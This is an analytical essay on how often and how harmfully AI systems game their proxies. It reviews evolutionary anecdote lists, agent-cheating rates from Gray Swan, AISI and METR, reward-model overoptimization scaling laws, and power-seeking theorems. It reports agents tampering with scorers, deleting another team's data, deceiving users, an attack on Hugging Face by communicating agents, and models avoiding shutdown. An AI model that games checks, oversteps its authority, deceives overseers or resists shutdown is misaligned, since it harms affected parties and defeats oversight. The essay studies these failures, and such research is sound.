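The theorems so far explain how proxies can fail. They don't establish how often a real system will game its proxy, how much harm that will do, how capable the system must be before it starts, or why systems built the same way differ. Even the 19.3% rate of drops in true return came from an experiment. Observed cases provide evidence on all four questions, but their quality varies widely, from stories that researchers shared because they were funny to counts over hundreds of test runs.

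### Lists of striking examples

Lehman and colleagues gathered their evolutionary cases by sending a call for anecdotes to mailing lists in the field. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The people who submitted the chosen anecdotes became co-authors, so the accounts are mostly first-hand.

Much of the collection isn't about specification gaming. Its 32 anecdotes appear under 27 headings, and only 11 of those headings are in the groups on badly chosen fitness functions (the scores that evolution selects for) and exploited bugs. The other 16 describe evolved solutions that were better than anyone expected or that resembled something in biology. Lehman and colleagues were collecting surprises, so citing all the anecdotes as cases of gaming overstates the evidence.

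In 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, started the best-known list of examples from reinforcement learning. It combines several older lists with examples that readers send in. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) put the total at about 60. Some of the entries come from Lehman and colleagues' collection, so the two totals can't be added together.

Neither list records how many agents were trained in total, so neither can be used to calculate how often agents gamed their objectives. The same 60 examples could have come from 600 trained agents, a rate of one in ten, or from 600,000, a rate of one in ten thousand.

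The lists may overstate or understate how common gaming is. People remember and submit the entertaining cases, which makes gaming look stranger than it usually is. But researchers also tend to fix a faulty score, rerun the experiment and publish only the final result. Lehman and colleagues say this is the convention for academic papers, and they believe selecting for the wrong thing is probably the most common way evolution surprises the people who use it. They suggest surveying researchers to find out how common surprises are. Without such a survey, the lists show which kinds of failure are possible, which takes only one well-documented case of each kind.

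### How often systems game their proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, reported both their failures and their successes. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each of nine imperfect proxies, across four simulated environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. In the five settings they counted as gaming, larger networks led to lower true reward. The results differed by the type of error in the proxy.

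| How the proxy differs from the true objective | Proxies tested | Proxies with gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the right things with the wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Uses a different measure for the same idea, such as average speed for short commutes | 4 | 3 |
| Measures the right thing in too small an area | 1 | 1 |

Nine proxies are too few to establish a pattern, but the first row fits the earlier finding that a badly weighted proxy sometimes does little harm.

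The count of five also depends on some debatable judgements. In the insulin environment, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. This counts as gaming only because Pan and colleagues chose the patient's expected costs as the true objective; a doctor might have called it a success. In Riverraid, some agents scored well by exploiting a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level. That proxy still counts as one of the four without gaming, because larger networks generally did better on the true objective too. Reversing both judgements would still give five out of nine, but would change which proxies make up the five.

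Testers of language models now publish rates of gaming over many runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. Agents could cheat by tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, or crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using.

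The rates in December 2026 ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model could get 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others, while a model at 62.8% must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios. The seven lowest rates were all for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the developer doesn't explain all of the variation, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%, about an eighth of Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

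These are all language models built with deep learning. A theorem that applied equally to all of them couldn't explain an almost eightyfold difference between the best and the worst. Explaining it would require a premise that holds for one model but not another, or holds to a different degree.

Rates of gaming also vary with the test, so a single overall rate for a model would mean little. METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 gamed the score in about 30% of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of 1,087 runs on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested that this might be partly because the model could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench.

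The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, found a narrower range. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In its computer-security tests, a model has to find hidden text while staying within the limits of the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, based on 475 runs per model. With that many runs, chance alone can easily shift a rate by three percentage points, so the figures don't show a real difference between the three OpenAI models.

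Comparing rates between testers is harder still. AISI counts any action that breaks the rules or leaves the task's scope to take a shortcut to the goal. NIST, the US government's standards institute, analysed old test records and reported only successful cheating. Its staff checked every case its software flagged, but the software may have missed others, so NIST warns readers to treat the figures as a record of what the tool detected. All these testers use tasks where cheating is possible and detectable. Nobody has published a comparable rate for the ordinary requests people make of these models.

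### How much harm it does

Most of the known cases did little harm. In the evolutionary collection, researchers usually lost an experiment and then wrote a better fitness function. Among language models, the harm ranges from a fabricated summary in a test to an attack on another company.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers more serious cases. In 25 of the incidents, an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five, it took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This list, too, lacks a total count of agent runs, so it can't be used to calculate how often such incidents occur. Eighteen of the incidents came from METR's own capability evaluations, and METR left out some of the cheating attempts it had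 found there.

The most serious public case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a computer-security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated that August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. If so, the pursuit of a score harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. The theorems about reward functions could not have predicted this harm, because it depended on what the agents could reach from inside the test.

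A system doesn't need much intelligence to tamper with its surroundings. The evolutionary collection contains a program that deleted the files holding the correct answers, after which every program in the population got a perfect score. Wang and colleagues arrange reward hacking in four levels: exaggerating surface features such as length, faking the reasoning, manipulating the evaluator, and tampering with files, tests or tools. They argue that systems move up these levels as they become more capable, but random changes and selection were enough to produce the program that deleted the files, which belongs at the highest level. Capable systems can, however, do more damage by tampering.

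Gray Swan's tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that this cheating predicts more serious offences. Checking how well it does so would require separate measurements on high-stakes tasks.

### When gaming begins

Pan and colleagues varied the size of their networks by factors of between 100 and 10,000. In four of the five settings with gaming, the true reward fell suddenly at some size, and the networks' behaviour changed in kind. For example, when the proxy was average traffic speed, the smaller networks let cars merge from the on-ramp, but the larger ones blocked it. The performance of the smaller networks gave little warning of these changes.

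Increasing other capabilities could also do harm. In another traffic test, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. This type of proxy had been classed as harmless in the comparison of network sizes, so whether gaming appears can depend on which capability is increased.

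They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how much each policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. Each detector failed on at least one task, scoring below 60% where guessing would score 50%.

AISI found that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, according to CyberScoop, a news site about computer security. The researchers suspected that differences in training and alignment techniques were responsible. This doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues, who kept the proxy fixed and changed the size of the network. AISI compared finished models, whose developers had used different rewards and made different efforts to prevent cheating. A developer can make a model both more capable and less inclined to cheat, which would hide any effect of capability alone.

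Other experiments follow one system through its training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models to solve programming problems, with an incomplete set of tests as the proxy. They deliberately left three loopholes in the tests. One let a program pass by returning an object that evaluated as equal to whatever the test compared it with. They measured the true objective with a complete set of tests that they did not use in training.

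In the main example, the pass rate on the proxy tests rose to 86%, so a developer who watched only those tests would have seen steady progress. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 of training and then fell to 12%. Over the last 60 steps, the share of solutions that passed the proxy tests but failed the complete ones rose to nearly 65%.

There was some warning of the cheating in this case. At each stage, Beigi and colleagues asked the model whether a given solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how a program could exploit the difference. The model became better at answering before it began to cheat often, and its answers predicted later cheating even when it still cheated rarely. When the researchers switched to rewarding correct solutions, the cheating subsided but the knowledge remained, and the cheating quickly returned once they restored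 the faulty tests. Pan and colleagues found less warning, perhaps because they looked for it in their agents' actions. A traffic controller can't answer questions about its test as a language model can.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided with the grader more often. This is some of the most direct evidence that a trained language model itself pursues its score, a bridging premise that is otherwise hard to check. However, the evidence comes from one training run of one model, and most developers do include safety training.

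### The same proxy under different optimizers

In most of the record, the effects of the proxy are hard to separate from those of the optimizer, because each system had its own proxy and optimizer. Researchers can separate them by applying different optimizers to the same proxy.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true objective, because human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons to serve as proxies. They then optimized language models of the GPT-3 family against each proxy, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and measured the gold score.

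The gold score rose and then fell under both optimizers, but along different curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gains in gold score roughly followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. None of the theorems in the earlier sections gives this curve or the values of α and β.

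The formulas also imply that the gain disappears at twice its peak distance under best-of-n and at about 2.7 times its peak distance under reinforcement learning. If best-of-n peaked at 100 samples, the formula implies that the gold score would return to its starting value at about 5 million samples. A developer who noticed the decline before then would still have a higher gold score than at the start.

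Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for a similar effect, so when measured by KL divergence, it seemed to both improve and degrade the model more slowly. When measured by proxy score, the two optimizers looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare different optimizers. In practice, this makes it hard to apply a limit on optimization pressure from one kind of system to another.

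Gao and colleagues also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This differs from the results of Pan and colleagues, whose larger networks gamed their proxies more. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, so there may be a threshold they didn't reach. The gold model and the proxies also shared an architecture, so they may have shared mistakes that a human judge would have noticed.

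*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the comparison to methods that train on people's preferences without building a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgements stood in for the true objective. The decline still occurred without an explicit proxy, and the same formula as for reinforcement learning fitted the results.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the amount of preference data matters. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion and learned from up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested best-of-n and a method that shifts probability towards answers with high proxy scores. In both cases, the achievable gain grew roughly as

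√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. This rule explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the results. It implies that more data helps very slowly. When data is the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues also prove a bound of the same form, under the assumption that true rewards follow a normal distribution.

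*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) adds prompts to the comparison. A developer can improve a system by changing the model's weights, selecting among its answers, or revising the written instructions it receives with every request. Wahi calculated what would happen in a tiny model with five possible outputs and two proxies, and ran no new experiments on language models. Proxy A overrates two outputs that are rare at the start, and proxy B overrates the most common one. The starting true value is 0.31. The table gives results calculated from Wahi's numbers, with "reweighting" as a simple stand-in for training.

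| Optimizer | Proxy A: highest true value on the way | Proxy A: true value at the strongest pressure tested | Proxy B: true value at the strongest pressure tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the outputs | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Limited adjustment, as a stand-in for prompts | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, the limited adjustment is the safest of the three because it can't concentrate on a single rare output. With proxy B, that limit gives no protection, since the overrated output is already common. Wahi concludes that no kind of optimizer is safest for every proxy. The example supports this, although proxy B is a strange choice for a designer. Its correlation with the true value is about −0.4 among the outputs the system produces at the start, so a modest check would have ruled it out. Proxy A, at 0.93, would pass.

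Wahi also describes a case from a working system. Revising a prompt, with no change to the model's weights, raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured. The system became no more precise at identifying defects.

### How independent the three paradigms are

The inductive argument assumes that evolution, reinforcement learning and language-model training have little in common. If gaming in all three has a hidden common cause, the argument overstates the support for its conclusion by treating them as independent evidence.

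Reinforcement learning and language-model training overlap a great deal. Pan and colleagues trained their traffic and pandemic agents with proximal policy optimization, and Gao and colleagues used the same algorithm on language models. Most of the language-model cases here come from systems trained partly with reinforcement learning, so they aren't evidence from a wholly separate paradigm. Wahi's prompt revision and best-of-n sampling are better evidence of that kind, because the gaming arose without any change to the weights.

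The evolutionary cases are more distinct, but some of them also overlap with the others. In one, an evolutionary algorithm tuned a neural network to play the Atari game Q\*bert, and the network exploited bugs in the game to score points. Reinforcement learning researchers use the same games and scores, and similar networks. Many of the other evolutionary cases depend on flaws in physics simulators, which reinforcement learning agents also exploit.

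The designers' habits also recur. GenProg, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the models of Beigi and colleagues all faced automatic checks that covered only part of the task. Lehman and colleagues point out that people write software tests with human programmers in mind, and that fitness functions often leave out things an expert finds too obvious to mention. Both habits would produce exploitable proxies whatever the optimizer.

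Some gaming by language models could also be imitation, since their training text includes many discussions of reward hacking, probably including the famous examples. Imitation can't explain the evolutionary cases, which are older and involved no such text. But it could make language models game their tests more readily, or in more familiar ways, than a system that had never read about gaming.

Selective reporting affects all three, though not equally. The evolutionary collection and Krakovna's list consist entirely of selected cases. Gray Swan and AISI publish rates for every model they test, but they choose the tasks.

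How much these connections matter depends on which ones a successor paradigm would share. If people still write its proxies and still leave out what seems obvious, cases that arose from those habits remain relevant. A system built without reinforcement learning or human text might behave differently if gaming depends on something particular to either. Evolutionary search is the best check on that possibility, because it can work without gradients or human text, but nobody has counted how often it goes wrong.

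## Whether the theorems make the case record redundant

Euclid proved that the angles of every triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees, so measuring triangles adds nothing to the proof. If the theorems about proxies work the same way, the evolved programs and fabricated summaries in the case record are useful for teaching but not for forecasting.

But a triangle on the Earth's surface can have three right angles. If it runs from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way round the equator and back to the Pole, its angles add up to 270 degrees. Euclid's proof is still correct, but it assumes a flat surface. Anyone using it has to know whether their surface is flat, and they may have to measure some triangles to find out.

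### The case for relying on theory

The best reason to want a forecast from theory is that some harms may happen only once. If a severe loss were irreversible, it would enter the record too late to be of use, but a theorem such as that of Marklund and colleagues can show the risk in advance. Proofs also avoid two problems the record has, because it contains few reliable denominators and its three kinds of optimizer overlap.

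Wang and Huang are among the most confident advocates of this route. They observe that developers patch one kind of gaming only for another to appear in some dimension that nobody was monitoring, and they take this as a sign that the cause is structural. They also want theory to predict the direction of gaming before anyone releases the system. Their **distortion index** divides the weight a system effectively gives to some dimension of quality by the weight its designer gives it. For a measured dimension, the index is

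λr/w + (1 − λ),

where, as before, r is how much the evaluation rewards the dimension, w is how much the designer values it, and λ is how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. Suppose λ is 0.5 and human raters reward agreeable answers twice as much as the designer would. The index for agreeableness is then 1.5, and because this is above 1, Wang and Huang predict that the system will flatter its users. A developer can often calculate r directly from the reward model, so there would be no need to wait for examples.

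*Take Goodhart Seriously* reaches its forecast by a longer argument, in a framework meant to fit every learning paradigm. The framework treats learning as a search through a class of functions for the one that minimizes an objective. The paper gives three reasons why the result never quite satisfies the objective: the class may not contain the ideal function, the training data are finite, and the search stops before it finds the best function available. Designers also can't write down exactly what they want. So there is always some gap between what they intend and what the system does. The paper then brings in the theorems about tails, in which strong optimization can turn such a gap into a loss. It calls this outcome "a plausible default" for general-purpose AI and concludes that optimization without a principled limit is liable to end in loss of control.

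### Where the forecasts go beyond the proofs

It is hard to dispute that some gap between the proxy and the goal always exists, but whether that gap is harmful is an empirical question. *Take Goodhart Seriously* concedes that the results about tails hold only for specific families of distributions, but argues that favourable outcomes are unlikely because the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves free. This is a reasonable guess about AI systems, but no theorem supports it.

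If training leaves a system short of its objective, as the paper supposes at the start, the system also puts less pressure on the proxy than a theorem about exact maximizers assumes. The paper lists early stopping as one source of the shortfall and later recommends it as a safeguard.

To connect the theory to real systems, the paper cites the boat that circled for power-ups and experiments in which models tried to avoid being shut down. It also cites reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, that were told to beat a chess program and exploited flaws in the game's software once they inferred that they couldn't win legally. The theorems aren't enough without these cases, which give some reason to think that real gaps are of the harmful kind.

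Wang and Huang's own standard requires testing their model against cases. They assume only that systems behave as if they maximized a weighted sum, and they write that "the model's validity rests on predictive accuracy, not mechanistic fidelity". We can only learn how accurately the model predicts from cases, and Wang and Huang leave the experiments to future work.

The mathematics can also be wrong. Suppose there are three dimensions of quality, which the designer values equally, and quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. With λ at 0.5, the evaluation rewards one dimension slightly too much (r = 1.2), another far too much (r = 5) and the last not at all. The distortion indices are 1.1, 3 and 0.5. According to the paper, an index above 1 means the dimension gets more effort than it should. But the system divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights,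 so the first dimension gets about 12% of the effort when it should get a third, because the heavily rewarded dimension draws effort away from it too. A simple experiment would have exposed the mistake.

The main theorem, that the system always produces less value than it could, has a smaller flaw. If the best plan already puts no effort into the unmeasured dimension, the system loses no value by ignoring it. The theorem needs an extra condition to exclude this case, such as that the first bit of effort in every dimension is extremely valuable. This flaw and the faulty proof about best-of-n sampling suggest that a forecaster should keep some doubt about a new theorem as well as about its premises.

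Experiments can test premises directly. When developers train a language model with a penalty for departing from its base model, standard theory gives the best trade-off between reward and penalty. At that optimum, the model's response to a change in reward is inversely proportional to β, the strength of the penalty. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), researchers raised the reward for certain kinds of formatting and trained for 400 steps at different values of β. The response levelled off below the theoretical optimum. Cutting β to a quarter should have made the final response four times as large, but the fitted trend implies it became only about 1.9 times as large.

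The researchers conjecture that training has a hidden resistance that acts like an additional penalty. In a related test, they found the same effect when they raised the reward but not when they lowered it. Anyone relying on a theorem about the optimum would therefore have overestimated how much this training run changed the model, and could not have known by how much without running it.

### When the record would be redundant

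The case record is redundant for a forecast when the forecaster knows that the premises of a correct theorem hold for the new system. If the cleaning robot's owner can read its score and knows what its battery allows and that its planner picks the highest-scoring plan, the owner can deduce the outcome without any record of past gaming.

Even if the theorems' premises hold for existing systems, they may not hold for a successor. Direct tests of the successor would be better evidence than either the theorems or the record, and once those tests existed, old cases from other kinds of AI would add little. The record is most useful before then, when people have to make decisions about a system that nobody can inspect.

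An invented example shows how much the case record could add. Suppose a theorem proves that gaming follows whenever certain premises hold. Hypothesis A says that the premises hold in every paradigm. Hypothesis B says that they hold in a random half of paradigms, and that gaming appears only in those. A forecaster who considers the two hypotheses equally likely and knows of no cases should give a new paradigm a 75% chance of gaming (50% × 100% + 50% × 50%).

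Now suppose that gaming has appeared in three paradigms. This was certain under hypothesis A but had a one-in-eight chance under hypothesis B. The probability of A rises to 8/9, and the forecast probability of gaming in the next paradigm rises to about 94%. If the three paradigms have so much in common that they provide only as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones, the forecast is about 87%.

| Initial confidence that the premises hold everywhere | Theory alone | With three recurrences worth 1.5 | With three independent recurrences |
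|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 62% | 74% |
| 50% | 75% | 87% | 94% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the forecaster is already certain of the premises, so the cases don't change the forecast. The cases matter most to someone who seriously doubts the premises. A single paradigm without gaming would matter even more than another paradigm with it, because it would rule out hypothesis A and lower the forecast to 50%.

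If the realistic alternative to A is less extreme than B, the example exaggerates how much recurrences can raise the forecast. If, under B, gaming occurred in 90% of paradigms, the forecast would start at 95% and three independent recurrences would raise it only to 96%. The percentages also cover only whether gaming appears, not how often or how severely.

### Getting from a model to the world

Philosophers of science have studied this problem mostly in economics and physics, where people also prove things about simplified models and want to apply the results. Robert Sugden's *Credible Worlds* (2000) discusses Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even if every coin would stay in a mixed neighbourhood, the board tends to end up sharply divided.

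Sugden argues that we draw conclusions about a real city from the checkerboard by induction, not deduction. The checkerboard is an imaginary city, and inferring something about a real city from it is much like inferring something about one city from observations of several others. The inference is more convincing when the imaginary city is credible, meaning that it could be real given what we know about how the world works.

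The theorem about neglected attributes also concerns an imaginary world, where everything of value takes resources and the optimizer pushes its score to the maximum. The result is certain in that world, but applying it to a social network takes Sugden's inductive step. Evidence that measured and unmeasured attributes compete makes that step safer. Many of the recorded cases happened in simulators, so applying them to the real world takes an inductive step too, although a simulated highway where self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps is closer to a real road than an equation is.

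Some simplifications are safer than others. In *The Vanity of Rigour in Economics* (1999), Nancy Cartwright compares economic models with Galileo's experiments on falling and rolling bodies. Galileo tried to remove influences such as friction to see what gravity does by itself. The result is useful outside the experiment because gravity still pulls when friction is present. Economists have few general laws to reason from, so to prove anything they often have to add detailed assumptions about the structure of an imaginary economy. The proof is rigorous, but the result may depend on those assumptions, and there may be no reason to expect it anywhere else.

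Cartwright's contrast helps sort the assumptions behind the theorems about proxies. Competition for resources looks like gravity. If a social network would lose advertising when its community turned nasty, this would partly offset the pull of resources away from well-being without removing it. Marklund and colleagues' assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent looks more like one of Cartwright's structural details, because it removes no disturbance and the size of the result can depend almost entirely on it, as the earlier example of grouped outcomes showed.

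Induction from cases still needs premises. *A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton 2003) compares two inferences with the same form: "Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all do" and "Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all do." The first is good and the second is bad, because chemical elements are generally uniform in such properties, while "wax" covers many different substances. Norton concludes that facts about the subject matter, rather than any universal rule of inference, justify an induction.

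A forecaster who counts paradigms has to ask whether ways of building AI are more like samples of bismuth, which all melt at the same temperature, or samples of wax, which don't. The calculation above treated the next paradigm as another draw from the same pool, which is the assumption in doubt. A better argument would identify a fact that the old and new paradigms share. One candidate is the human habit of leaving the obvious out of a proxy. The theorems help show which shared facts matter. If nearly any proxy that omits an attribute that takes resources to provide leads to neglect of that attribute, then it matters a great deal whether the next paradigm's proxies have such omissions, and hardly at all whether it uses neural networks.

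Physicists have long worked with proofs that something is impossible, which they call no-go theorems. Radin Dardashti (2021), in *No-go theorems*, argues that they often drew the wrong lesson from them. In the 1960s, for example, physicists tried to combine the symmetries of space and time with the internal symmetries of particles. A series of results, including a theorem by Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula, seemed to show that no interesting combination was possible. But the proofs assumed that the symmetries formed a mathematical structure called a Lie algebra. Physicists later used a more general structure and arrived at supersymmetry, which combines the two kinds of symmetry in a way the theorem had seemed to exclude.

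Dardashti advises reading a no-go theorem as a list of things that can't all be true, and then asking which to give up. For the theorem by Skalse and colleagues, the list includes a finite Markov decision process, an open set of policies, a proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward, and a guarantee that improving the proxy never does harm. A designer can give up the open set, or settle for a weaker guarantee near a base policy. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a new kind of AI will meet all the other conditions and so lack the guarantee.

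### An earlier attempt to forecast from theorems

AI safety research has a precedent for this. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) wanted to test an old informal argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. They defined an agent's **power** in a given state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible reward functions. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open.

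Suppose a robot can end up permanently in one of four conditions: switched off, or working in the kitchen, the attic or the garden. Only the long-run reward matters, and the four conditions have four different rewards. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and six of them give the highest reward to being switched off. In the other 18, the optimal policy avoids the off switch. If there were 99 places to work, the optimal policy would avoid the off switch for 99% of assignments.

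This result doesn't depend on how anyone builds the robot, but it is a limited basis for forecasts about future AI. The 99% is a share of reward functions, and developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling numbers. A developer who wanted the robot to accept shutdown could give that the highest reward. The theorem also describes optimal policies, which training rarely produces.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, pressed Turner on the second point by asking what the optimal policy for a human being would look like. It would presumably involve being born with vast knowledge, so we can learn nothing from it about how people actually behave. Ngo said an optimal policy is more like a cheat sheet than a skill, and that the two look alike only in very simple tasks. Ngo also pointed out that the goals an agent learns may be quite different from the reward function used to train it.

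Turner first defended the work as a necessary simplification, arguing that researchers have to start somewhere. Some training algorithms provably converge to the optimal policy, but Turner acknowledged that nobody uses those versions of the algorithms for serious tasks. Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right to call the focus on optimal policies misguided, and that ignoring the objection had been a serious error. Turner still thinks the theorems show something interesting about agents that plan towards goals of their own.

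In a later discussion of what training selects for, Turner compared careless reasoning about selection to that of a gunsmith who knows about evolution but not about animals. The gunsmith concludes that wolves will eventually evolve sniper rifles, because wolves with rifles would leave more offspring. But no series of mutations leads to a rifle. Similarly, a behaviour that would earn the highest reward may never occur during training, and training can't reinforce what never occurs.

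The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) makes a wider critique. It argues that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges and fall short of supporting the fear that AI agents will disempower humanity. Part of the difficulty is that an agent can have more "power" in the technical sense without taking anything from anyone. For example, a robot that stays on to clean the kitchen has more power than one that has switched itself off. *Take Goodhart Seriously* relies on the same family of results for the last step of its forecast, but mentions Thorstad's paper only as one that disputes the conclusion.

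Some of these objections have good replies. Turner argued in the original exchange that we can learn something about excellent play from a result about perfect play. You may not know how Garry Kasparov will open a chess game, but you can be sure he won't let a beginner win in two moves. If staying switched on is plainly better for an agent's goal, a capable agent will probably notice, even if it is far from optimal. This reply is convincing for an agent that plans towards a goal that shutdown would frustrate, but it doesn't help us decide whether training will produce such an agent.

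Other researchers replaced the weak premises. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to many imperfect ways of making decisions, provided that changing a parameter can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. This covers far more systems, but the result still holds only for most settings of the parameter, and developers don't pick settings at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) considered only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and proved that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The proof depends on the assumption that training gives the agent a goal from that set, which is the kind of premise Ngo had questioned.

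The power-seeking theorems are still correct as mathematics, and they made a vague argument precise enough for critics to find its weak points. But for some years the main result seemed to predict how trained systems would behave, when it was about optimal ones. Evidence from training runs would have made the difference obvious.

### Generality at the price of content

The premises become harder to satisfy as a prediction becomes more specific. At the most general extreme, a result can cover every system because it doesn't predict anything about any of them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a clear example. They ask how the average level of some trait, such as flattery, changes when a training step makes some of a model's outputs more likely and others less so. Let s be the amount of the trait in an output, and let ω be the output's new probability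 divided by its old one. If each output keeps its trait, then

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the outputs that become more likely tend to have more of the trait. Biologists know this as part of the **Price equation**, which describes how natural selection changes a population. (Another term covers traits that change within the same output, as an internal feature of a network can.)

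Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering, and a training step makes each of them 1.5 times as likely. Then 15% will be flattering, and the covariance is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, which equals the change. If the step had made them half as likely, the covariance would have been −0.05 and the equation would still have held. It holds for evolution, reinforcement learning and any later method that shifts probability between outputs, because it follows from the definition of an average. For the same reason, it can't predict whether flattery will rise or fall until someone has measured ω and s.

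Soubki and colleagues learned something from their measurements that the equation doesn't contain. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint from the user in each question, and rewarded only correct answers. The share of hints that were right varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The reward didn't depend on whether the model followed the hint, but following hints had coincided with correct answers often enough for training to reinforce it. To forecast this result, someone would need to know how accurate the hints were, and that this model could learn to follow hints more easily than it could learn arithmetic.

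They also ran an artificial example with 512 prompts and 16 possible outputs for each. Traits correlated with good outputs spread, and traits negatively correlated with them became rarer. A trait that no output displays can't spread or become rarer, however well it would have scored.

A framework can make sharper predictions if it models a particular kind of training in more detail. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces one such framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that people can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. It predicts, for example, that for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such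 as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still take over if the training is diverse enough.

An example with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose a model begins with a separate habit for each training environment and a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. The strategy starts at a millionth of the weight of any habit. Training lasts 200 steps, divided equally between the environments, and each step multiplies the weight of whatever works in that environment by 1.1. The general strategy therefore grows at every step, while each habit grows only during the steps in its own environment.

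| Number of environments | Steps that strengthen each habit | Steps that strengthen the general strategy | Final weight of the general strategy, relative to each habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 73 |

The general strategy overtakes the habits once there are four environments, even though the amount of training stays the same. A developer could act on this prediction by changing the mix of training tasks, which makes it far more useful than "some proxy will misorder some pair of policies".

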